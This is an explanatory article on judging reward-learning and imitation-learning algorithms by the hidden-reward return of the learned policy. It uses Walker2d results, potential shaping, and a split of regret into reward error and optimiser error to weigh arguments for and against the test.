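# Evaluating reward learning and imitation learning by the return of the learned policy

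## Reward learning, imitation learning and the hidden-reward test

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Specification learning instead infers a reward function or a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions) from human data, such as demonstrations of the task or comparisons between two attempts at it. Reward learning outputs a reward function, and is also called inverse reinforcement learning when the data are demonstrations. Imitation learning outputs a policy. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020),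 a suite of small diagnostic tasks, treats the two as one family, and researchers mostly test them in the same way.

Researchers test reward learning and imitation learning algorithms on a simulated task that already has a reward function. They withhold this function, called the hidden reward, from the algorithm and then use it to score the learned policy.

### One run on a walking task

Walker2d is a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) counted 66 environments in the literature and found that six of them, including Walker2d, account for more than 80% of all uses. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the current version defines the built-in reward as a term for moving forward, plus a bonus of 1 for each step in which the walker stays upright, minus a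 small penalty for control effort. An episode lasts 1,000 steps by default.

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) ran several algorithms from *imitation*, their library of open-source implementations, on a version of this task. The algorithms received demonstrations from an expert policy but no reward. The researchers then ran each learned policy for about 50 episodes, added up the hidden reward, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They also switched off the rule that ends an episode when the walker falls, because episodes of varying length had confounded earlier evaluations.

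| Policy | Mean total of hidden reward | Score (random 0, expert 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −22 | 0 |
| AIRL (adversarial reward learning) | 722 | 0.28 |
| Behavioural cloning (supervised copying) | 2,512 | 0.94 |
| GAIL (adversarial imitation) | 2,643 | 0.99 |
| Expert | 2,673 | 1 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 100 points either side, so the table does not clearly distinguish GAIL from the expert, and barely distinguishes it from behavioural cloning. AIRL's shortfall is far too large to be explained by noise.

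Recent work still uses this design. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives each algorithm 64 expert trajectories and uses cumulative reward to compare its method with behavioural cloning and GAIL on Walker2d. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) compares a new method with behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL and about a dozen others by normalised reward on Walker2d and three similar tasks.

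### States, actions, return and regret

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t the environment is in a state sₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) lists the walker's state as 17 numbers and its action as six. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and each episode's starting state is drawn from a separate distribution. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition.

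The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and a policy's expected return is the average over the episodes that it produces:

G(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Benchmark tables, the one for the walker among them, usually report the plain sum (γ = 1) even when the algorithm discounts during training. True return is return under the hidden reward. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and regret is the distance from it:

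regret(π) = max G − G(π), with the maximum over all policies

Regret, the gap between the maximum possible return and the learned policy's return, is the natural measure of failure, but nobody knows the maximum on a task like walking. The expert's return is an imperfect substitute. On the Half Cheetah task, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues measured a return of 3,465 for their expert and 4,172 for DAgger, an imitation algorithm that queries the expert during training. The difference is too large for the expert to have been optimal.

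### What the algorithms do and what they output

Behavioural cloning is the simplest of the common methods. It fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. It needs no interaction with the environment and produces only a policy. Ho and Ermon used it as a baseline, training on 70% of the state-action pairs and stopping when the error on the other 30% no longer fell. The method's known weakness is compounding error. A small mistake takes the agent to a state slightly unlike any in the data, where another mistake is more likely.

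Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's own algorithm, alternates between two updates. First, the current policy acts in the environment, and a classifier called the discriminator trains to separate the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. Then the policy takes a small reinforcement-learning step, with the discriminator's output as its training signal, towards behaviour that the discriminator classes as the expert's. In theory, repeating these updates makes the policy visit the same distribution of states and actions as the expert. GAIL uses few demonstrations but a great deal of simulation (for the walker, 500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs, or 25 million in all). It produces both a policy and a discriminator, but the discriminator does not work as a learned reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain why in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial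 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Once the policy matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so its output carries no information about the task.

AIRL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, is what Fu and colleagues built to get a usable reward out of the same loop. They give the discriminator a fixed form,

D(s, a, s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where f = g(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

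so that the current policy's own action probability is part of the classifier and f has to account for the rest. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which works out to f − log π(a | s): the reward f plus a bonus for keeping behaviour varied. The function g is the learned reward that the researcher keeps. The function h is there to soak up terms that help in the training environment and would mislead elsewhere. If g depends on the state alone, the hidden reward does too, and the dynamics are deterministic and sufficiently connected, then at the optimum g equals the hidden reward up to a constant. AIRL therefore outputs a policy and a reward, with the reward meant for reuse. On the standard benchmarks, though, Fu and colleagues let g depend on actions as well, since transfer was not at issue there, and so gave up that guarantee.

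Learning from preference comparisons dispenses with demonstrations. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. The algorithm fits a reward function r̂ so that the summed rewards of the clips predict the choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp Σ r̂(clip 1) / (exp Σ r̂(clip 1) + exp Σ r̂(clip 2))

If clip 1 has a predicted total one unit higher than clip 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is about 73%. The policy trains on r̂ throughout, and its new behaviour supplies new clips, which are used to keep fitting r̂. The method therefore learns a reward and, from it, a policy. A benchmark doesn't need human judges. Christiano and colleagues also used a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with more hidden reward, and they compared 350, 700 and 1,400 of its labels with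 700 human labels on simulated robot tasks.

### The rollout method

The usual way to judge a learned reward is to train a policy on it and look at how that policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the "rollout method" in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. On a benchmark with a hidden reward, the policy is judged by its return under that reward.

1. Choose an environment that has a reward function, and train an expert on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.
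2. Record demonstrations from the expert, or label pairs of clips by their hidden reward.
3. Run the learning algorithm on these data, with access to the environment if it needs it but never to the reward.
4. Obtain a policy. With a learned reward, this means running a policy optimiser, the reinforcement-learning procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. GAIL and AIRL have already trained one inside their loop, the generator policy, and researchers usually score that. Behavioural cloning has no reward to optimise, so its policy goes straight to the next step.
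5. Run the policy for a number of fresh episodes (between 5 and 100 in the papers that Gavenski and colleagues surveyed) and average the true return.
6. Put the average on a common scale.

The scale is linear, with a random policy at 0 and the expert at 1:

score(π) = (G(π) − G(random)) / (G(expert) − G(random))

For AIRL on the walker this gives (722 + 22) / (2,673 + 22), or 0.28. Some authors multiply the result by 100. Freire and colleagues use this convention to show behavioural cloning, GAIL, AIRL and preference learning in a single grid, across tasks whose raw rewards can't be compared directly. However, they assign 1 to an optimal policy, which they can find because their tasks are simpler.

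A score of 1 means that the student matched its expert, so its meaning depends on how good that expert is. Gavenski and colleagues give the example of a task that counts as solved at a return of 100, where a student who earns 75 scores 1 if the teacher also earns 75, but 0.75 if the teacher earns 100. Experts also differ between published data sets. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report that the Walker2d expert in *Minari*, a library of recorded data sets, earns 1.49 times the return of the reference expert in D4RL, the older collection that most papers use. They warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The demonstrator can also be a different policy from the reference expert. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which uses the D4RL scale, where the reference expert scores 100, the demonstrator scores 88 on Half Cheetah and 117 on Ant,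 a four-legged walker, so perfect imitation would earn a different score on each task.

### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Different reward functions can have the same optimal policy, which makes a policy's score a less clear guide to the learned reward. Two of the reasons for this overlap follow from simple algebra.

Positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same number above zero. Every return grows or shrinks by that factor, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

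R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel in pairs over an episode. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Over an infinite episode with bounded potentials and γ below 1, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect, so R′ and R have the same optimal policies.

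A two-state example shows how different the rewards can look. An agent can move between states A and B or stay put, with γ = 0.9. The original reward is 1 for every step that ends in B and 0 otherwise. Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

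Going to B and staying there is optimal in both columns, whichever state the policy starts from, although the shaped column might suggest that the designer cares about arriving in B and is indifferent to being there. Starting from A, this policy has a return of 10 in both columns (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … in the original, 10 + 0 + 0 + … in the shaped one), and the policy that shuttles between A and B forever has a return of about 5.3 in both. Starting from B, every policy's shaped return is exactly 10 lower than its original return.

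Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping always preserves the optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward beyond shaping and positive rescaling may make some other policy optimal. In a particular environment, other changes to the reward can also preserve the optimal policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues give the example of an agent that can reach any of three states, where the user prefers A to B and B to C. An algorithm that wrongly learns the order A, C, B still produces an agent that goes to A. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

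Subtracting a learned reward from the hidden one, entry by entry, would mark the shaped column above as badly wrong even though it is faultless. Reward distances, which compare reward functions without training a policy, therefore have to cancel shaping and scale first. Rewards that share their optimal policies are also not equally easy to optimise. Fu and colleagues note that shaping can speed up learning a good deal. On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues got better policies from human comparisons than from the hidden reward itself, and they suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped. A higher true return can thus come from a reward that is easier to optimise but no closer to what the person wants.

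### What a gap in return leaves open

On the walker, AIRL scored about 1,900 points below GAIL. AIRL may have inferred a poor reward, the policy optimiser may have failed to exploit a reasonable one, or the settings may have suited GAIL better. Regret does not distinguish between these explanations. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues observe that AIRL's inventors never tested it on the walker, so the algorithm may do badly there. The inventors did report good results on a customised version of Ant, but the library's AIRL scored close to random on the standard version.

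Similar returns are also hard to interpret. When Fu and colleagues gave GAIL and AIRL 50 demonstrations each, the returns were 1,359 and 1,239 on Ant, 140 and 139 on Swimmer, and 1,643 and 1,840 on Half Cheetah. They call the difference negligible. Yet AIRL had produced a reward function for later use, while GAIL had produced a discriminator that tends towards a constant, and this distinction can't be seen in the returns. What does a difference in true return between two methods show, then, about what each has learned?

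## The case for scoring policies by the hidden reward

Defenders of the hidden-reward test argue that a difference in true return shows which method gives the user a better agent, which is what the user needs to know. Someone who buys a table-cleaning robot needs it to clean well, and the reward function and other numbers that an algorithm computed during training matter only through their effect on the cleaning.

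Other measures of behaviour can miss how well the agent does the task. Gavenski and colleagues describe an agent that follows the expert's path but stops right before the goal. A metric that measures distance along the whole trajectory can rank this agent above one that reaches the goal by a different route. Counting the states in which the agent and the expert choose different actions has a similar flaw. Arora and Doshi (2021) point out in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* that one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task but barely change the count. True return reflects the failure in both cases, provided that the hidden reward depends on reaching the goal.

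Most researchers measure agents this way. In the imitation learning literature, Gavenski and colleagues found 50 metrics, and those based on the environment's reward were the most common. They counted 109 uses of quantitative metrics, which also include distances, success rates and prediction accuracy, and 10 uses of qualitative ones, such as questionnaires and tests in which people guess whether a human or a program is playing. This is partly because human judges take time and money, whereas a simulator provides the hidden reward for free. The popularity of return is therefore weak evidence that it is the right measure.

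### From recovering a reward to matching an expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave two purposes for inferring a reward from behaviour: to acquire a skill from an expert, and to find out what reward a natural system is maximizing. Scoring by return suits the first purpose much better than the second. The main obstacle to inferring a reward, which they called degeneracy, is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes every policy optimal. They suggested heuristics that favour a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but such a reward need not be the expert's own.

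Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent could do without the expert's own reward. Their motivating task was driving on a highway. They could drive competently, they wrote, but did not believe that they could specify a reward function for driving well. They therefore assumed only that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. One feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. Under this assumption, a policy's return depends only on its feature expectations μ(π), the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average:

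μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ], and so G(π) = w · μ(π)

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to a chosen tolerance ε. Some mixture of the collected policies, which picks one at random at the start of each episode, then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. The algorithm guesses at the reward in every round, but Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee doesn't depend on recovering the true one.

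### Why an imitator need not know the reward

The guarantee takes one line:

|G(π) − G(expert)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ(expert))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds if the weight vector has length at most 1. The argument does not depend on which weights the expert has, so the same bound ε holds for every reward in the class, including the hidden one.

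Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator gives a concrete case. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned to imitate each demonstration. For the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first and then preferred lanes further to the right, they report these averages for six of the 15 features:

| Feature | Demonstration | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
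| Off the road, left | 0.0000 | 0.0004 |
| Left lane | 0.1325 | 0.0904 |
| Middle lane | 0.2033 | 0.2287 |
| Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 |
| Off the road, right | 0.0658 | 0.0764 |

The distance between the two columns is about 0.05, so no weighting of these six features with length at most 1 separates the two drivers by more than that per step. For example, someone who cared only about being in the left lane would find the learned driver worse by 0.042 per step, and someone who cared only about the right lane would find it slightly better. The match was looser for the "nasty" style, in which the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible. The distance there is about 0.19, mainly because the learned driver spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the demonstrator 47%. Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm had qualitatively captured all five styles, but the bound is much weaker for this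 one.

An algorithm has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from a finite number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with k features, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations to come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states does not appear in the formula. If the hidden reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in the approximation.

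They tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and γ = 0.99. No return on this grid can exceed 100. The formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations to be 95% sure that the learned policy's return is within 10 of the expert's. In practice, a few were enough to approach the expert's performance.

This experiment was already a hidden-reward test. Abbeel and Ng generated a random reward, withheld it, and plotted the learned policy's value as a fraction of the expert's. Their method needed far fewer demonstrations than three baselines that copied the expert's actions, but the set-up favored it in two ways. The algorithm could call an exact planner that knew the dynamics, which did not help the baselines. It also returned a set of policies and was scored on the best one, which only someone with the hidden reward could have identified.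 In the driving simulator, which had no hidden reward, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection and reported no return.

### From features to visited states and actions

By 2016, researchers commonly evaluated inverse reinforcement learning by the behaviour it produced. This led Ho and Ermon to question whether an algorithm should learn a reward at all if its true goal is to act like the expert, since learning a reward takes a lot of computation and does not directly yield actions.

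Their answer, GAIL, rests on a more general form of the matching argument. They replaced feature expectations with the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times that a policy is expected to take action a in state s. If the reward depends on the state and action, return is the sum of ρ(s, a) R(s, a) over all pairs, and so

|G(π) − G(expert)| ≤ max |R| × Σ |ρ(s, a) − ρ_expert(s, a)|

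With γ = 0.99, each policy's occupancies add up to 100. Suppose the learned policy spends 1% of that total on different state-action pairs from the expert. The absolute differences in occupancy then sum to 2, since the misplaced visits count once where they are missing and once where they are extra. The returns therefore differ by at most 2 under any reward function with values between -1 and 1.

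Ho and Ermon also proved that, with no restriction or penalty on the reward, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. On this view, learning a reward is an indirect way of matching behaviour. But exact matching is a poor aim with finite data, because most state-action pairs in a large environment never occur in the demonstrations, and the learner would have to avoid them all. GAIL instead penalises the mismatch smoothly.

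A matching guarantee holds only for the class of rewards it covers. Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with two methods that considered only rewards that were weighted sums of fixed features. One of these methods used Abbeel and Ng's reward class. On Ant, both methods did consistently worse than random actions. Ho and Ermon had warned that such methods fail when no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour. This is a plausible cause of the Ant result, though the experiment didn't isolate it.

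### One scale for policies and rewards

Because they measured return, Ho and Ermon could compare behavioural cloning, GAIL and the two feature-based methods on the same normalised scale in the same experiments, although only the feature-based methods fit an explicit reward. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never scored above 0.6, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. On Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Someone choosing a method for a new task needs comparisons like these, and a measure of the distance between reward functions can't provide them because cloning doesn't learn a reward function.

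A technical objection is that any policy, even a cloned one, can be turned into a reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows how to do this for agents that receive a bonus equal to β times the entropy (randomness) of their action choices. For such an agent, the reward β log π(a | s) makes π the optimal policy. But this reward only restates the policy. It makes the same action probabilities optimal under any dynamics, because it is based on the expert's habits and contains nothing about the results those habits were meant to achieve. Comparing it with the hidden reward would therefore reveal little about whether cloning had captured the task.

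Return weights each mistake by how much it reduces the hidden reward. Success rates and distances between trajectories can also rank both reward learning and imitation learning methods, but a success rate reduces each episode to a pass or a fail, and a trajectory distance counts harmless departures from the expert along with harmful ones.

### Errors that don't matter and errors that do

Arora and Doshi argue that subtracting the learned reward from the true one is not a useful test, because rescaling alone can make the difference large without changing the optimal policies. They add that two rewards that differ at only a few state-action pairs can lead to very different behaviour.

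Arora and Doshi favour a measure called inverse learning error. For each state, it compares the expected return of the expert's policy with that of the learned policy, using the true reward for both. The error is zero whenever both policies are optimal, even if they choose different actions. Arora and Doshi also recommend the measure for checking how well a method generalises, because it covers every state, whereas the usual benchmark score averages only over the environment's ordinary starting states.

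Either version handles harmless differences between the learned and hidden rewards automatically. If the policy optimiser finds an optimal policy, rescaling and potential shaping do not lower the policy's return, so the researcher needs no special mathematics to cancel them. Differences that are harmless only in a particular environment do not lower it either. If the agent cannot enter a room, for example, a learned reward that is badly wrong about that room will not affect the policy's return.

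A learned reward can have a very small average error and still lead to a bad policy. For example, an environment might have 1,000 possible transitions and a hidden reward of 1 for each step spent at a goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward is correct on 999 transitions but assigns 2 instead of 0 to waiting in a dead end, so its average error is 0.002. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever at the goal has a return of 10 under the learned reward, and waiting forever in the dead end has a return of 20. If both are one step from the start, a competent optimiser sends the agent to the dead end, where its true return is zero. The demonstrations would not have revealed the error, because the expert never went to the dead end.

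Defenders of return therefore see it as a strength that the test involves an optimiser. Training a policy means searching for behaviour that scores highly under the learned reward, and this search tends to find cases where that reward is too high. A score computed on a fixed dataset can miss these cases, and in experiments with language models and robots, such scores have mispredicted how the trained policies behave. The deployed agent will depend on the data, the reward model and the optimiser, so defenders want a test that includes all three.

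### Closeness of behaviour and error in the reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat imitating the expert and recovering the reward as separate goals, with a measure for each. Imitation error is a statistical divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's. Reward-estimation error is a weighted distance between the learned reward's parameters and a reference set. The distribution of trajectories is what matters for imitation in the same environment, but recovering the reward matters in its own right if someone plans to use it in a new environment.

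For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the squared reward-estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The imitation error does too, down to whatever error remains for the best reward in the class. They also prove that, once n is large enough, the two measures nearly coincide. If θ* is the best parameter vector in the class and θ̂ the learned one, the squared reward error

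(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ* − θ̂)

equals, up to constant factors, the divergence between the trajectories that the two rewards induce. The matrix H is responsible for this. It measures how sharply the learning objective curves in each direction, and it gives zero weight to changes in the reward that leave the agent's behaviour the same.

This result supports using behaviour as a measure, within limits. In the training environment, close behaviour implies a small error in every aspect of the reward that affects behaviour there. But H depends on that environment's dynamics, so an error that has almost no weight there may have a great deal under different dynamics, and it would be hard to detect from behaviour in the training environment.

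Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the gap in return directly, for a learner that matches the expert's average rewards over a fixed number of steps:

G(expert) − G(π) ≤ β Δ_H + 2 Δₙ

Here Δₙ is the largest error, over all rewards in the class, in estimating the expert's return from n demonstrations. Δ_H is the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies, and its term is zero if the agent receives no entropy bonus. If the rewards are weighted sums of features, Δₙ shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations. The bound holds for any test reward in the class, even when no reward in the class can reproduce the expert's full behaviour. Because the learner uses the dynamics, the bound also avoids the compounding error of behavioural cloning, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the task.

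The paper is purely theoretical and calls for experiments on practical problems. Still, its bound shows that a learner can be sure of a high return without having identified the hidden reward. That is a good reason for benchmarks to score an imitator by its return and not to treat the score as a measure of the reward it learned.

Defenders of the test can accept this, because their claim is limited to the environment and optimiser used. The limit matters most for reward learning, whose advocates often promise more than imitation. Abbeel and Ng justified learning a reward by the field's premise that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi note that a slight change in an environment's noise can make a policy unusable while the reward remains valid. A return measured in the original environment doesn't test that advantage, and a different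 optimiser might get a different return from the same reward. Arora and Doshi also concede that no single metric is complete, and that inverse learning error can be used only during development because it requires the true reward and dynamics. Even within the tested environment, the return can overstate or understate the quality of the learned reward.

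## The case that the score is confounded

Critics of the hidden-reward test accept that it shows how well an agent performs, but they object to using the score to measure what the algorithm learned from the human data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) write in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that judging a reward function by the policy trained on it "conflates deficiencies in the reward function with those of the policy search algorithm".

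A score is confounded when it varies with causes other than the quality of what the algorithm learned, and those causes differ between the methods being compared. A slippery floor that takes 10 points off every method's return doesn't confound the comparison, because the gaps between methods stay the same. But if one method relies on a policy optimiser that often fails and another uses no optimiser, the gap between them partly reflects the optimiser. Freire and colleagues built their small diagnostic tasks for this reason. Each task tests a single ability or flaw, whereas they warn that performance on a more general task "has many confounders".

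### Reward error and optimiser error

For a method that learns a reward, simple algebra separates the two causes. Let π* be a policy with the highest possible true return, π̂ a policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and π the policy that training produced. Adding and subtracting G(π̂) in the definition of regret gives

regret(π) = [G(π*) − G(π̂)] + [G(π̂) − G(π)]

The first bracket is the reward error, the true return that the user would lose even with a perfect optimiser. The second bracket is the optimiser error, the difference in true return between the optimal policy for the learned reward and the trained policy. All three returns are computed with the hidden reward.

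Critics of the test want to know the reward error, which is never negative because no policy beats π*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of how developers train language models on human preferences, singles out the same quantity with the sign reversed, which is the true utility of the response that maximizes the learned reward minus the true utility of the best response. The dead-end example in the previous section showed that average error in the learned reward is no substitute for this quantity.

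Reward error also depends on the environment as well as the reward, since π* and π̂ are optimal only for particular dynamics and starting states. It is ambiguous when several policies are optimal under the learned reward but differ in true return. In the extreme case, the learned reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes averaging the true return over all the policies that are optimal for the learned reward, but does not use this remedy because finding even one optimal policy is intractable on long tasks with continuous states. The walker is such a task, so a researcher who scores AIRL on it can measure the sum of the two errors but cannot separate them.

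Behavioural cloning's regret cannot be split this way, because without a learned reward there is no π̂. The regret can come from causes such as too few demonstrations or compounding error, but not from failing to optimise a learned reward. A researcher could convert the cloned policy into a reward under which it is optimal, as the previous section described, but this would set the optimiser error to zero by construction and assign all the regret to reward error, which would not explain the regret.

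Suppose the best possible return on some task is 100. Reward learner X infers a reward whose ideal policy would earn 95, but its optimiser finds only a policy that earns 60. An imitator earns 75. The test puts the imitator 15 points ahead, although X lost only 5 points to its reward and the other 35 to its optimiser. X would overtake the imitator with the same inferred reward if it lost fewer than 20 points to its optimiser.

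Optimiser error can also be negative. Training aims to maximise the learned reward, so a policy that is suboptimal for that reward may still earn a higher hidden return than the optimal one. Suppose reward learner Y infers a reward with a loophole, a place far from the start where the learned reward is high and the hidden reward is zero. The optimal policy for the learned reward goes there and earns a hidden return of 20. A weak optimiser never finds the loophole and instead produces an ordinary, well-behaved policy that earns 70.

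| Method | True return, ideal policy | True return, trained policy | Reward error | Optimiser error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learner X | 95 | 60 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Reward learner Y | 20 | 70 | 80 | −50 | 30 |
| Imitator | – | 75 | – | – | 25 |

Y looks better than X when judged by regret, though its reward is far worse. A stronger optimiser would raise X's score towards 95 and lower Y's towards 20. Someone who chose Y based on this test and later upgraded the optimiser would get a worse agent.

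Defenders of the test could fairly answer that the 60, the 70 and the 75 are all correct. With this optimiser the imitator delivers the best agent, and a user who has to deploy tomorrow should take it. But we can't infer from these numbers which algorithm learned the most about the task, or which is worth developing further.

### False negatives and false positives

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues describe two ways the rollout method misleads. It produces a false negative when the learned reward matches what the user wants but the reinforcement-learning algorithm fails to maximize it, and a false positive when the policy behaves well even though the reward is wrong.

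False negatives are large optimiser errors, and even a perfect reward can cause one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which benchmarks methods that use language models to write and revise reward functions, gives the example of a robotics reward that is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. This reward expresses the designer's aim well but can be too sparse for a policy to learn from efficiently. An algorithm that recovered it exactly might score close to zero, while one that recovered a shaped version with the same optimal policies might score well, even though neither has any reward error.

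In a false positive, the reward error is small in the test environment but large in another. The three-state example from the first section shows how abrupt the change can be. The agent goes to one of three states, and its return is the value of that state.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Learned value | 10 | 0 | 5 |

While A is reachable, the ideal policy for the learned reward goes to A and earns 10, the most any policy can. A random policy earns 5 on average, so the normalised score is a perfect 1. The learned reward wrongly ranks C above B, but even a perfect optimiser would not reveal this. If the way to A is blocked, the best available return is 5, at B, but the same learned reward leads the agent to C, where it earns 0. A random choice between B and C earns 2.5 on average, so the normalised score drops to −1.

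This can happen even if no state disappears. Gleave and colleagues constructed two rewards, Path and Cliff, for a 3×3 grid. If the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which follows the middle row. A researcher who used one as the hidden true reward and learned the other would measure zero regret. If the agent sometimes slips, the optimal policies differ. Cliff gives a penalty of −4 for falling off one side of the middle row, so its optimal policy follows the top row instead, accepting a penalty of −1 to stay away from the edge. As a rough estimate, assume that the detour adds a total penalty of 1 and that an agent on the middle row falls once with probability p. Ignoring discounting, the detour is better when 4p > 1, which means a risk of falling above 25%.

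These rewards were designed to make a point, but ordinary training can produce the same kind of fault. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied a grid in which an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. They fitted a neural network to the true reward on an expert's transitions. The network output about 1 whenever no goal block was visible in the image after the transition. This matches the true reward in this environment because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by feeding the network edited images. With the goal block deleted, it output close to 1, and with a second goal block added, it output close to 0 even when the agent had reached the first.

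Policies trained on this reward and on the true one nevertheless had almost identical true returns, even in a version of the grid with goals in both corners, where the learned reward's values were badly off. Michaud and colleagues point out that adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it would expose the fault. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and get a true return of zero. They did not run this version, but the prediction follows directly from the function that the network computes.

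A policy can also score well under a harmful reward, even in the environment where it was trained. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of rewards that robots learn from images, reports that a policy's success rate can rise during training while the policy acts on the wrong object more often.

How much a false positive matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If A will always be reachable, confusing B with C does the user no harm. It matters if the researcher claims that the learned reward can be reused elsewhere.

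### A shared optimiser

Defenders can reply that careful experiments remove much of the confounding, most obviously by using the same policy optimiser, code, settings and amount of simulation for every learned reward.

This control matters because the code alone can decide the result. Freire and colleagues ran two public implementations of AIRL on a curve-following task. One came close to the expert and the other did worse than random. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* controls for such differences more thoroughly than most work. It expresses 14 published methods as settings of a single program, so that methods that share a step run the same code for it, and it compares six of them with matched budgets for policy training. The aim is to keep even small differences, such as how a program breaks ties, from becoming confounders. The rule for choosing which policy snapshot to keep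 should be controlled too. Of the 30 design choices that the paper tested, only four clearly improved results, and one of these was to keep the snapshot that scored highest on the reward it was trained on.

A shared optimiser thus removes differences in the strength of the optimiser and the quality of its code. It leaves three problems.

Using the same optimiser for every reward-learning method can't make the comparison with behavioural cloning fair, since cloning has no reward to optimise. In the constructed example, X and Y already share an optimiser, and comparing X with the imitator is still misleading.

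The same optimiser may also suit one reward better than another, so using it for every reward does not make the optimiser errors equal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that, for language models, which reward model produces the best policy depends on the language model that training starts from, and that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy.

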